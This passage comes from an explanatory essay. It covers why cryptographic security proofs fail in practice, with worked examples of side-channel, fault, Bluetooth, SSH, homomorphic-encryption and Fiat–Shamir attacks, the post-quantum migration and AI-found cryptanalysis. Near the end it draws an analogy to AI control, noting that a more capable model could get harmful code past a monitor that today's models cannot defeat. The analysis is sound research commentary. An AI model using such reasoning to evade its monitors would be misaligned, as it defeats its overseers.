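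These proofs also assume that the processor's timing leaks nothing beyond what the model lists. This assumption can fail too, because many processors change their clock speed according to power use, so the same instructions can take different amounts of time when their power use differs. But engineers can test the specific processor features that the assumption concerns, and one set of tests can serve every program that runs on that processor. A limit on total leaked bits would have to hold against every possible measurement of every device. Constant-time verification therefore gives users a narrower guarantee that is much easier to support.

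### Power measurements and deliberate faults

An attacker who can hold a device or place a sensor near it can measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions. Constant-time code does not prevent this. The usual defence is masking, which splits each secret value into several random pieces so that no single piece reveals anything about the value. Masking makes attacks harder, but *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification* (2026) cites an attack that broke an implementation of Kyber with fifth-order masking, in which each secret is split into six pieces.

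Some attackers interfere with the computation instead of only measuring it, and a defence against one kind of attack can make another possible. To reduce the timing leak about which digits of a key are 0, a designer might make the device perform a dummy multiplication at each 0 and throw away the result. In the earlier example with x = 13, the device would multiply y⁶ by y at the third digit and then continue with y⁶. An attacker who causes an error during that multiplication, perhaps by briefly disturbing the power supply, will still get the correct answer, y¹³. An error at any other digit would change the answer. Koblitz and Menezes point out that the attacker can therefore find the 0s by checking which errors have no effect.

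Attackers do not always need physical access to cause errors. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a computer's memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows change. *SLasH-DSA* (2025) describes such an attack on the widely used OpenSSL library's implementation of SLH-DSA, a new signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. For one of the standard's parameter sets, the attacker could forge a signature on any message after eight hours of hammering and about 24 minutes of further computation. A mode that the standard permits but OpenSSL does not use by default was even weaker. With another parameter set, attacking that mode took an hour of hammering and two and a half minutes of computation. In the standard definition of a secure signature, the challenger always computes signatures correctly, so a proof under that definition does not cover an adversary who can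 make the signer miscalculate.

Other post-quantum schemes have similar weaknesses. *A Statistical Side-Channel Risk Model for Timing Variability in Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) reviews timing, power, electromagnetic and fault attacks on several families of schemes, and recommends that evaluators test for both leaks and deliberately induced faults. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that formally verified code for ML-KEM is now available, but that devices attackers can physically access still need masking and protection against faults. The guide also warns that software must not reveal through errors, timing or logs whether it has rejected an ML-KEM ciphertext, because leaks of this kind exposed TLS to padding attacks. Tests of an implementation can also be unreliable. The guide's own test program recorded a pass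 even when a test reported that the algorithm it was supposed to check had not been compiled.

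## Proofs about a protocol that differs from the deployed one

A model mismatch is a difference between the system or adversary in a proof and the real one. Side channels are one source, but a proof can also fail to cover an attack on a device that leaks nothing physically. The protocol in the proof may differ slightly from the one engineers built, people may use a scheme in a way the definition leaves out, or the proof may replace a component with an ideal version that cannot exist.

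### Bluetooth pairing

Before two Bluetooth devices can communicate securely, their owner has to pair them so that they agree on a secret key. In the numeric comparison mode, both devices display a six-digit code, and the owner presses a button if the codes match. Comparing the codes should expose an intruder who alters the messages between the devices.

The devices, Alice and Bob, calculate with points on an elliptic curve. These are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy

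y² = x³ + cx + d,

where c and d are fixed and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. There is a rule for adding two points to get a third, and everyone knows a starting point P. Pairing then works as follows:

1. Alice picks a secret number a, adds P to itself a times and sends Bob the result, A = aP = (x1, y1). Bob picks b and sends her B = bP = (x2, y2).
2. Alice computes aB and Bob computes bA. Both get abP, and its x-coordinate is their key.
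3. They exchange two random numbers. Each device hashes these together with x1 and x2, and displays six digits of the result.

(The protocol also has a commitment step, which doesn't affect the attack below.)

In *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode* (2009), Lindell gave what he called a rigorous proof that this mode was secure. But as Koblitz and Menezes explain, he treated the curve as an abstract group, whose elements can be added but have no coordinates. In his version of step 3, the devices therefore hash the whole points A and B, whereas real devices hash only x1 and x2.

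The difference is harmless only if the points are on the curve, which the Bluetooth specification did not require devices to check. Only two points on a given curve share an x-coordinate, (x, y) and (x, −y), and swapping one for the other does not change the key. Nine years after Lindell's proof, Biham and Neumann's *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing* described an intruder who replaces A with (x1, 0) and B with (x2, 0). The codes still match because they do not depend on y1 or y2.

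A device that receives such a point keeps calculating, because the rule for adding points uses c but not d. For example, with ordinary numbers, the point (−3, 2) is on the curve y² = x³ − 3x + 22. If the intruder changes it to (−3, 0), it is on y² = x³ − 3x + 18 instead, and the device's formulas still work. To add a point to itself, the device finds where the tangent at that point meets the curve again. When y is 0, the tangent is vertical and doesn't meet the curve again, so the result is the "point at infinity", which acts as zero in this arithmetic.

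If Q is the altered point, then 2Q is zero, 3Q is Q, 4Q is zero, and so on. Bob's result is therefore zero if his secret number is even and Q if it is odd. The same is true of Alice. This leaves four equally likely cases:

| Alice's secret | Bob's secret | Alice's key | Bob's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | 0 |
| even | odd | 0 | x1 |
| odd | even | x2 | 0 |
| odd | odd | x2 | x1 |

The devices agree on a key only if both secrets are even, which happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%. The key is then 0, and the intruder can read everything. Otherwise the pairing fails.

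A more active intruder can succeed half the time. Every key in the table is public, so the intruder can intercept the message in which Alice confirms her key and work out which of the two keys she has. If it is x2, the intruder guesses Bob's key and forges a confirmation to match. This adds another 25 percentage points to the chance of success, though the intruder must then decrypt and re-encrypt all later messages whenever Alice's and Bob's keys differ. The protocol's designers aimed to limit an intruder's chance to one in a million.

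Lindell's theorem does not cover this attack. In the protocol he analysed, Alice would hash A and the altered B, while Bob would hash the altered A and the original B, so their codes would match only about once in a million attempts. Biham and Neumann found that Android's Bluetooth software and chips from Qualcomm, Broadcom and Intel were vulnerable.

In *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite*, Fischlin and Sanina point out that Lindell's proof uses public keys to identify which two devices are in the same session, but the standard lets devices reuse those keys in several sessions. Earlier proofs also mostly covered one pairing mode at a time, although many devices support several. In one attack, an intruder starts pairing with one device in numeric comparison mode, so that it displays a six-digit code, and with the other in a mode where the owner types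 in a code. The owner types in the displayed code, and both devices pair with the intruder. Proofs about single AI models could similarly miss problems that arise when developers deploy several models together.

Attacks like this rule out the usual guarantee, so Fischlin and Sanina proved a weaker one. Two devices' later connections are secure if the intruder was absent when they first paired and the owner has turned off older, weaker options.

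### SSH

Administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to remote computers. In 2002 Bellare and others found a theoretical weakness in its encryption and proved that several slightly modified versions were secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks. In their model, as in every model of shared-key encryption at the time, the adversary submits a whole ciphertext and the recipient decrypts it in one operation.

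A real server receives data in pieces and has to work out where each packet ends. SSH put the packet's length in its first four bytes and encrypted it with the rest. The server therefore had to decrypt the first block and act on it before it could check the authentication tag at the end. In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, used this to read part of a message encrypted in CBC mode, which combines each message block with the previous ciphertext block:

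1. The attacker intercepts a ciphertext block C_j and sends it to the server as the start of a new packet.
2. The server decrypts the block, takes the first four bytes as the packet's length and waits for that much data.
3. The attacker sends random blocks one at a time until the server reports a bad tag. The amount of data sent reveals the length.
4. That length is the first four bytes of D(C_j) ⊕ C′, where C′ is the block the server received just before C_j. The attacker knows C′ and the original previous block, C_{j−1}, so XORing the length with the first four bytes of each gives the first four bytes of the secret message block.

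A random four-byte length averages 2^31 bytes, so the attacker would have to send about two gigabytes. OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation, made the attack harder by rejecting any length above 2^18, and a random length is within that limit with probability 2^−14. It also required the packet to be a whole number of 16-byte blocks, which is true for one random length in 16. The attack therefore worked about once in 2^18 (262,000) attempts, and each attempt broke the connection. But if a program reconnects automatically and sends the same password each time, the attacker can keep trying.

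The attack also works on one of the versions that Bellare and his co-authors had proved secure. They had recognised that decryption could fail in several ways, but in their model the adversary could not tell one failure from another. The same omission exposed TLS to padding attacks. Their model also did not account for encrypted data that determines how much more data the server will read.

Paterson and Watson's *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (2010) extended the model and proved that SSH was secure with a different encryption mode. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues worked more closely from deployed software in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*. They found no formal specification for one popular mode, so they extracted a description from OpenSSH's source code. They then proved confidentiality and integrity for three modes as OpenSSH implemented them.

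Two scans, in late 2015 and January 2016, each found that about a million of roughly 17 million servers were probably still vulnerable to the 2009 attack. OpenSSH had tried to block the attack by no longer revealing the packet length through the amount of data it accepted, but an attacker could still estimate it from the server's response time. Packet Storm describes a later attack on three widely used modes that deletes packets from the start of an encrypted connection without either side noticing.

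### Approximate homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. For instance, a hospital could send encrypted patient records to a cloud company, which would compute an encrypted average for the hospital to decrypt. In 2017 Cheon and others introduced an approximate form that allows small errors in the result, which suits statistics and machine learning.

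The scheme met the standard definition of security against chosen-plaintext attacks, in which the adversary never sees anything decrypted. But a hospital might publish the decrypted average. *Making CKKS More Secure*, by the developers of the OpenFHE encryption library, explains why publishing it had seemed safe. The argument assumes that the result is exact, so an adversary who chooses the numbers and knows the calculation can work out the result itself and learns nothing new from seeing it decrypted.

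In 2021 Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio pointed out that the error in an approximate result can give away the key. A toy version of the scheme shows how. Let the secret key be s = 7 and do all arithmetic modulo 101. To encrypt 20, the hospital picks a random number, a = 5, and a small random error, 1. It sends the server a and

b = 20 + 1 − 5 × 7 = −14, which is 87 modulo 101.

To decrypt, the hospital computes b + a·s = 87 + 35 = 122, which is 21 modulo 101. If it publishes 21 as the approximate answer, the server can write

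87 + 5s = 21 (modulo 101),

which gives 5s = 35 and s = 7. An exact scheme would remove the error by rounding 21 to 20 before publication, and the server's equation would then contain an unknown error. Guessing one small error is easy, but real keys contain thousands of numbers, and solving the equations with an unknown error in each is the problem that these schemes assume is hard.

Li and Micciancio tested the attack on four major open-source libraries. They also proposed a stronger definition, in which the adversary may see decrypted results, but only for ciphertexts produced by honest encryption and calculation, which is much less than a chosen-ciphertext attack allows. In *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, Li, Micciancio and colleagues meet this definition by adding random noise to each result to hide the revealing error. The noise makes the answer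 less accurate, so Ogilvie (2025), in *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem*, looks for ways to use less of it.

The problem affects "exact" schemes as well as approximate ones. An exact scheme can occasionally return a wrong answer when the hidden error grows too large, and a wrong answer reveals something about that error. According to Black Alps' *The pitfalls of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024), researchers soon found that all the mainstream schemes were vulnerable in this way, and they disagreed about how to meet the new definition in practice.

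### The random-oracle model

Many proofs, including the one for OAEP, treat a hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary service that anyone can query. It returns a fresh random string for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated. A real hash function is a short public program, so nothing about its outputs is random once it has been chosen.

In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed that this difference can make a proof worthless. A simplified version of their counterexample starts with a secure signature scheme and adds one rule. Before signing a message, the signer runs it as a program, with the message itself as input. If the output equals the hash of the message, the signer reveals the secret key.

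With a random oracle, the scheme is still secure because the hash of each message is a fresh random string, and no program the adversary writes has a realistic chance of predicting it. With a real hash function, the adversary can ask for a signature on the hash function's own code. Running that code on the message gives the hash of the message, so the signer reveals the key. This attack works whichever real hash function the scheme uses.

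Nobody would design a signature scheme with such a rule, and many cryptographers concluded that proofs with random oracles were safe enough for sensible designs. These proofs are commonly used for the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains with a homework example. A student must lock the answers to 100 problems in separate boxes before learning which ten a professor will open at random. If half the answers are wrong, the chance that all ten are right is about one in 1,700.

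Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986 that a hash of the locked boxes should choose which ones to open. The student no longer needs the professor, and anyone can check the result later. But the student can keep preparing new sets of answers until the hash picks ten correct ones, so real systems make a lucky choice too rare to find by trial and error. In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved that this method is secure if the hash function is a random oracle.

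In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used the transformation to prove false statements in a commercially available system. The system used the GKR protocol, which lets someone prove that a program gives a certain output for a secret input. The prover first hashes the program, and further hashes determine which parts of the calculation to check.

The researchers wrote a program that contains the code of the hash function. A program cannot easily contain its own hash, because inserting the hash would change the program, so they supplied the hash as the secret input. The program can then calculate which parts the verifier will check and make those parts look correct. As in the 1998 counterexample, the attack works for any hash function and needs only its code.

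They also showed how to hide this program inside another. An altered homework-grading program would give every set of answers the same grade as the original, but a student could still "prove" that it had marked wrong answers correct. Blockchains use similar proofs to check calculations done by outside computers, so a false proof could be worth a lot of money.

Polyhedra, the company that sold the system, quickly released a patch. Both its patch and a later one by Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev require the program being checked to be simpler than the hash function, so that it cannot contain the hash function's code. Some applications need more complex programs, and Rothblum warns that other attacks may exist.

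Experts disagree about how much this matters. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the attack exciting in theory but highly contrived, and does not expect it to lead to practical breaks. Justin Thaler told Quanta Magazine that he was more worried in the near term about bugs in implementations. Some implementations have left the statement being proved out of the hash, which lets a cheat change the statement without changing the checks. Canetti considers the attack serious because programmers often modify code and somebody could slip in the malicious part unnoticed. A system that runs one well-audited program is therefore much safer than one that accepts programs from strangers.

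Proofs with random oracles are still useful despite the attack, because they rule out every attack that uses the hash function only by submitting inputs and reading outputs. An attacker therefore has to exploit the function's code or internal structure. Such attacks occur, as with the BUFF signatures described earlier, but in most known examples somebody designed the protocol to fail. Koblitz and Menezes think these proofs have a better record than proofs that ignore the structure of a group, such as Lindell's. He avoided random oracles, which many cryptographers would consider a strength, but his treatment of the curve left out a detail that mattered more than that choice.

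Designers would also find it hard to do without the model. Canetti says it is difficult to find an application whose security analysis doesn't use it. A standard for the Fiat–Shamir transformation was still being drafted in August 2026, when Orrù published a new version (*Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, 2026).

### Which mismatches were visible in advance

The proofs for Bluetooth and SSH were both about protocols that differed from the deployed ones, but the Bluetooth error was much easier to catch, because a reader could have found it by comparing the hash inputs in Lindell's proof with those in the specification. There had also been a warning in a 2008 patent, which described how an attacker could steal a device's private key by sending it points that were not on the curve. The specification then said that devices "should" protect themselves and offered three methods, one of which was to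 check the points. Most manufacturers chose to change their keys regularly instead, which does not stop Biham and Neumann's attack because the attack does not need the private key. According to Biham and Neumann, manufacturers patched their products and the specification changed after the attack.

The SSH specification contained a warning that the encrypted length "requires special care". But a reader could have seen that the proof was inadequate only by questioning an assumption that the whole field shared.

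The security definition for approximate homomorphic encryption did not fit how people used the scheme. A careful reader could have caught this in 2017 by asking why publishing decrypted results was assumed to be safe. The usual answer relied on exact decryption, and the new scheme's decryption was openly approximate. The same weakness was harder to see in exact schemes because their errors are rare. The Bluetooth attack that combines two pairing modes also depends on how the protocol is used. A reader could have noticed that the proofs covered only one mode, but finding the attack still took some ingenuity.

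With Fiat–Shamir, the fault was in the idealised hash function. A 1998 result had shown that a security proof using a random oracle does not guarantee security with a real hash function, but it did not show which practical systems would fail. In October 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a major blockchain, asked Rothblum to review its plan to offer a reward for attacks on Fiat–Shamir proofs. He found that its cryptographers had not heard of the existing counterexamples.

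## Quantum computers and the replacement of proven schemes

A security guarantee can lapse even when the definition is right, the proof is valid and the software matches both. Security definitions limit the adversary to feasible computation, and what is feasible depends on which machines people can build. A large quantum computer could perform computations that the proofs for most of today's public-key cryptography assume are infeasible.

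### Shor's algorithm

RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring. Diffie–Hellman key agreement relies on the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x from g and g^x modulo a prime. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both in polynomial time. To factor n = 77, for example:

1. Pick a number that shares no factor with n, such as 32.
2. Find the smallest r for which 32^r leaves a remainder of 1 modulo 77. The powers of 32 leave remainders of 32, 23, 43, 67, 65 and 1, and then repeat, so r = 6.
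3. Take the power halfway through the cycle, 32³, which is 43 modulo 77. Its square is 1, so 43² − 1 = 42 × 44 is a multiple of 77.
4. Find the factors that 42 and 44 share with 77, which are 7 and 11.

The method fails if r is odd or the halfway power is −1, and it must then be repeated with another starting number. At least half of the starting numbers work.

Only step 2 needs a quantum computer. For a 2048-bit n the cycle can have more than 10^600 entries, and no known method finds its length in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can hold a combination of many exponents and compute all their powers at once. Reading out the result at that point would give only one random power, so Shor's algorithm first applies a Fourier transform, which makes most of the possible results cancel out and leaves those close to a multiple of 1/r. For instance, a reading near 0.833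 suggests 5/6 and therefore r = 6.

For discrete logarithms, the algorithm looks for a repeating pattern in g^a · (g^x)^b. Raising a by x and lowering b by 1 leaves the value unchanged, so the pattern reveals x. The same method works on elliptic curves.

Shor's algorithm would also break the Goldwasser–Micali scheme, although the scheme's security theorem would remain true. Quantum attacks would weaken shared-key ciphers such as AES much less. The best general quantum attack on them, Grover's algorithm, still takes about 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit key.

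### How large a machine would break RSA-2048

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are prone to errors. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit, and this error correction takes up most of the machine. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a quantum computer with 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2048-bit RSA number in eight hours.

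Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, lowered the estimate to less than a million qubits running for less than a week on the same kind of hardware. The 2019 method used slightly more than three logical qubits for each bit of n and about 3 billion of the most resource-intensive operations. A later algorithm by other researchers needed only about half a logical qubit per bit but 2 trillion of these operations. Gidney made that algorithm much faster and stored its idle qubits more compactly.

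| Date of estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting, each qubit linked to four neighbours |
| May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Early 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Superconducting, each qubit linked to ten others |
| October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | Superconducting "cat" qubits |

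The 2026 figures depend on hardware that may be harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the design with ten links per qubit has no efficient method yet for decoding errors. It considers a machine with half a million qubits and simpler links more feasible for attacks on 256-bit elliptic curves. The latest estimate for RSA-2048 comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). Cat qubits greatly suppress one of the two main types of error, and the calculation assumes that this type never occurs. On the same assumption, at most 30,000 cat qubits could solve the discrete logarithm problem on Bitcoin's elliptic curve in an hour. The atom-based design in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) needs far more qubits, so the estimates do not follow a single downward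 trend.

Nobody has built a quantum computer that can break these schemes. But every figure in the table is an upper limit, because somebody may find a better way to do the calculation. The twentyfold fall between 2019 and 2025 required no progress in hardware, so anyone who judged the danger only by the size of existing machines would have missed it. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), AI agents formalised the attack on RSA-2048 with machine-checked proofs, using a circuit estimate of about 6,190 logical qubits.

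### What survived

In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three standards meant to resist quantum computers. One of them, ML-KEM, is a key-encapsulation mechanism, which lets two parties establish a shared secret key over a public channel. One party encrypts a random key under the other's public key, and both then use the random key with a cipher such as AES.

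Its security goal is the chosen-ciphertext definition from the early 1990s, adapted from messages to keys. The challenger gives the adversary a public key, a ciphertext, and either the key inside the ciphertext or a random string. The adversary can have any other ciphertext decrypted, and must say which of the two it received.

ML-KEM relies on a new hardness assumption, that it is hard to solve equations that each contain a small unknown error, like those in the homomorphic encryption example. Shor's algorithm does not solve them. The class of adversaries is also larger, since "feasible" now includes anything a quantum computer can do in polynomial time. The adversary's decryption requests are still non-quantum, because the honest parties still use ordinary computers.

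### Proofs that cryptographers had to redo

Some reductions needed no change to cover quantum adversaries. The Goldwasser–Micali reduction runs the adversary from start to finish and uses its answer, so it also works when the adversary is a quantum algorithm. Two common techniques are harder to adapt.

The first involves random oracles. In the ordinary proof for schemes like ML-KEM, as in the one for OAEP, the reduction answers decryption requests by finding the message in the adversary's calls to the hash function. But a real hash function is public, and a quantum adversary can run it on a combination of many inputs at once. If the reduction wrote down the inputs, it would disturb the combination, and the adversary might detect the disturbance.

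In 2011 Dan Boneh and others defined a version of the random-oracle model that allows quantum queries, and cryptographers began to redo the proofs. In 2019 Mark Zhandry found a way to record these queries with little disturbance. Several of the new proofs gave weaker bounds. For example, if a bound contains a square root, a limit of 2^−128 on an attacker's advantage against the underlying scheme gives a limit of only about 2^−64 against the complete scheme.

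The second technique is rewinding. In the homework example of the Fiat–Shamir transformation, a proof might run the student until the boxes are locked, see which ten answers come out, then return to the moment of locking and ask for a different ten. The reduction can save a copy of an ordinary program's state and restart from there, but it cannot copy an unknown quantum state, and reading an answer may destroy that state. John Watrous showed in 2006 how to rewind in some important cases. In 2014 Andris Ambainis, Ansis Rosmanis and Dominique Unruh gave evidence that the difficulty is sometimes real by showing that, in an idealised setting, some protocols are secure against ordinary adversaries but fail against quantum ones. Security proofs for Fiat–Shamir signatures against quantum adversaries followed in 2019.

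### Traffic recorded now and decrypted later

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and wait for a machine that can decrypt it. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years until an organisation finishes replacing its cryptography, and Z the number of years until a suitable quantum computer exists. Some data will be exposed if

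X + Y > Z.

Suppose secrets must last 10 years, migration takes 6, and a quantum computer that can break the old scheme arrives in 12. A message sent under the old scheme at the end of the migration must stay secret until year 16, but an eavesdropper can read it from year 12, so it is exposed for 10 + 6 − 12 = 4 years. A message sent in year 2 is just safe, because its secrecy period ends when the computer arrives, but any sent under the old scheme after that is exposed for some time. To avoid this, the organisation would have to finish migrating in two years.

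*NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that technology companies such as Microsoft have warned that a quantum computer able to break current public-key encryption could arrive in five years. Even an immediate migration would then come too late for messages from the past five years that still need protection, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy that an eavesdropper already has. After a padding attack, by contrast, servers can be patched.

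Replacing signature schemes is less urgent in this respect, because a forger needs a quantum computer while people still accept signatures under the old key. A recorded signature is usually of no use later. But the replacement can take longer, because browsers, websites and the authorities that issue certificates all have to support the new scheme.

### The timetable and progress so far

NIST's final plan is *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (IR 8547; Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), NIST will deprecate quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Organisations may still use deprecated algorithms at their own risk. The 2030 date applies to RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size, as Ivezic (2026) notes in *NIST IR 8547 Final*.

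An executive order of June 2026 sets earlier dates for the US government's high-value assets and high-impact systems, which must use post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. NIST estimates that adoption across all deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years. In October the Government Accountability Office found that none of 24 federal agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it examined.

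Key exchange on the web is much further ahead. About 70% of browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Browsers and large networks could add it through software updates. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that about 45% of relays in the Tor anonymity network supported it on their connections in June. Signatures lag behind, and the research organisation MITRE found the same pattern, according to Ivezic's *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*.

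### Replacements that fell to ordinary computers

An ordinary computer may be able to break a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Rainbow was a finalist for signatures in NIST's competition. Its public key is a system of quadratic equations that a forger has to solve. The key's owner can solve it easily by using its hidden structure. In February 2022 Ward Beullens exploited that structure to recover the secret key for Rainbow's smallest proposed parameters in about 53 hours on a laptop.

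In SIKE, a key-encapsulation mechanism, the secret was a map between two elliptic curves. Its public keys included where the map sends certain points, so that both parties could reach the same key. The method behind SIKE had been public since 2011. In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru combined those points with a theorem from 1997 and recovered a key for the smallest parameters in about an hour on a single processor core.

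Both attacks exploited something the designers had added to make a hard problem useful for cryptography. The general problems, solving random quadratic equations and finding a map between two curves without the extra points, still seem hard. Long study of those problems was therefore weaker evidence of the schemes' security than it seemed, and migrating to a new scheme can replace a familiar assumption with a less tested one.

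### Hybrid schemes

Engineers guard against this by combining an old scheme with a new one. The usual hybrid in web browsers runs X25519, an elliptic-curve form of Diffie–Hellman, alongside ML-KEM and derives the final key from both results. An eavesdropper must break both to recover the key. If somebody found a way to break ML-KEM on a laptop, X25519 would still protect the traffic. Only ML-KEM helps against a quantum computer, because Shor's algorithm breaks X25519.

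A hybrid can be vulnerable to chosen-ciphertext attacks even if both of its components are secure against them, depending on how it combines their keys. Suppose it XORs two keys, 9 and 5, to get 12, and the adversary sees the two ciphertexts, c1 and c2. The adversary can replace c2 with a ciphertext of a key it knows, such as 3, and ask for the decryption of the new pair. The chosen-ciphertext game allows this because the pair differs from the original. The answer is 9 ⊕ 3 = 10, and 10 ⊕ 3 gives back 9. Replacing c1 in the same way reveals 5, so the adversary can compute 12 and win the game. Hashing the two keys together with both ciphertexts prevents this attack.

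NIST's (2025) guidance on such mechanisms encourages combinations that preserve chosen-ciphertext security. In *SP 800-227 is published*, a mailing-list discussion of the guidance, one participant argues that NIST should require this once the older algorithms are gone. Hybrids also need extra computation and complicate systems, which creates more room for mistakes.

### AI-assisted cryptanalysis in 2026

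Anthropic's models had already weakened HAWK and broken KINDI, neither of which was widely used. On 30 November the company published four papers by an internal research version of Claude, all on lattice problems. One contains a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, the kind of structured lattice that ML-KEM uses.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed the work before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each component in the lattice and the number of components is fixed. When n doubles from 256 to 512, an attack that takes 2^n steps goes from 2^256 steps to 2^512. An attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps goes only from 2^64 to 2^81, so enlarging the lattice adds much less security.

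These figures show only how the number of operations grows. For the smallest version of ML-KEM, CIRG found that the real attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than earlier attacks that were already impractical. ML-KEM also keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by adding components. But CIRG expects improvements soon and cannot tell whether they will make the standards easier to break. It mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks follow from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow some searches must be.

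The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. The model found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but give attackers less to exploit. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in its standards. CIRG recommends continuing the migration, because a much smaller quantum computer would break the older schemes. It also advises using the highest practical security level, hybrids based on different kinds of mathematics, and systems that can switch schemes quickly.

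A second set of discoveries may be more urgent, but its details are secret. On 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some of the cryptography now in use, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said that the post-quantum standards are unaffected. They plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than intended. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that Cloudflare moved its migration target from 2029 to 2027.

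One cryptographer inferred from the National Security Agency's accompanying guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, including X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The agency asks operators to look for these curves but still accepts a larger curve and RSA as temporary measures. The security firm Bitsight reads the agency's list of what to look for as an inventory, which does not imply that anything on it is broken. Outsiders cannot settle the question because, as Soghoian (2026) understands it in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. If the inference is right, the security of many hybrid connections now depends mainly on ML-KEM, several years before anyone expected a quantum computer to break the curves.

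### Guarantees against an adversary that keeps improving

Quantum computers made the class of adversaries larger. An AI system that finds a new attack for ordinary computers does not expand that class, because the definition already covers every feasible algorithm, including undiscovered ones. Such an attack shows that the hardness assumption was always false. Cryptographic definitions are therefore fairly robust to progress in AI, since they limit the adversary's time and access but not its ingenuity.

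Many safety claims about AI systems depend on how ingenious the adversary is. Suppose a developer shows that none of today's models can get harmful code past a certain monitor. The result covers only those models, and a more capable one could overturn it with no more time or access. A claim about every algorithm within a fixed computing limit would last longer, but somebody would have to find a believable assumption to base it on.

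Such a budget also needs a margin. If the computing power available to an adversary grew fourfold each year, a margin of 2^40 would last 20 years. A better algorithm can eliminate a margin suddenly, as the attack on HAWK did. An AI developer would therefore need to know how quickly it could replace a safeguard as well as how strong the safeguard is now.

Mosca's inequality suggests how hard this could be. Cryptographers already agree on what their replacement must achieve and have published standards for it, yet NIST still allows 10 to 20 years for adoption. AI capabilities change much faster than that, and developers have no agreed definition of alignment for a replacement to meet. A developer that has publicly released a model's weights cannot withdraw them when the guarantee lapses, just as a sender cannot recall recorded traffic.

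## Formal definitions of privacy, fairness and copyright

Most people agree on what encryption should do, but they agree much less about privacy, fairness and copyright, where interests conflict and legislators or courts often decide what the words mean. Alignment is more like these goals than like encryption, so attempts to define them formally are a closer precedent. The attempt to define privacy is the most advanced.

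### Dalenius's aim

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that statistics compiled from confidential data, such as census answers, should reveal nothing about any individual that people could not have learned without the statistics. Semantic security is the same requirement applied to a ciphertext. But Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, showed that useful statistics cannot meet Dalenius's requirement.

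Her example treats a person's exact height as a secret. Suppose a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities, and somebody already knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can then calculate Gross's height from the published average, even if Gross is not in the database.

Dwork and Moni Naor's general proof uses the published statistics as the key of a one-time pad. Suppose a secret bit records whether Gross has a certain illness, and it is 1, for yes. An informant who has seen the data knows that the office will publish a count of 4,217, and represents it as 1 because it is odd. The informant XORs the two bits and passes on the result, 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. If nobody else can predict whether the count will be odd or even, the 0 reveals nothing by itself. Once the office publishes 4,217, anyone with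 the 0 can compute 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 and learn that Gross is ill. The proof also covers statistics with some random error. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) summarises the result as showing that any informative release violates Dalenius's condition for somebody with the right background knowledge.

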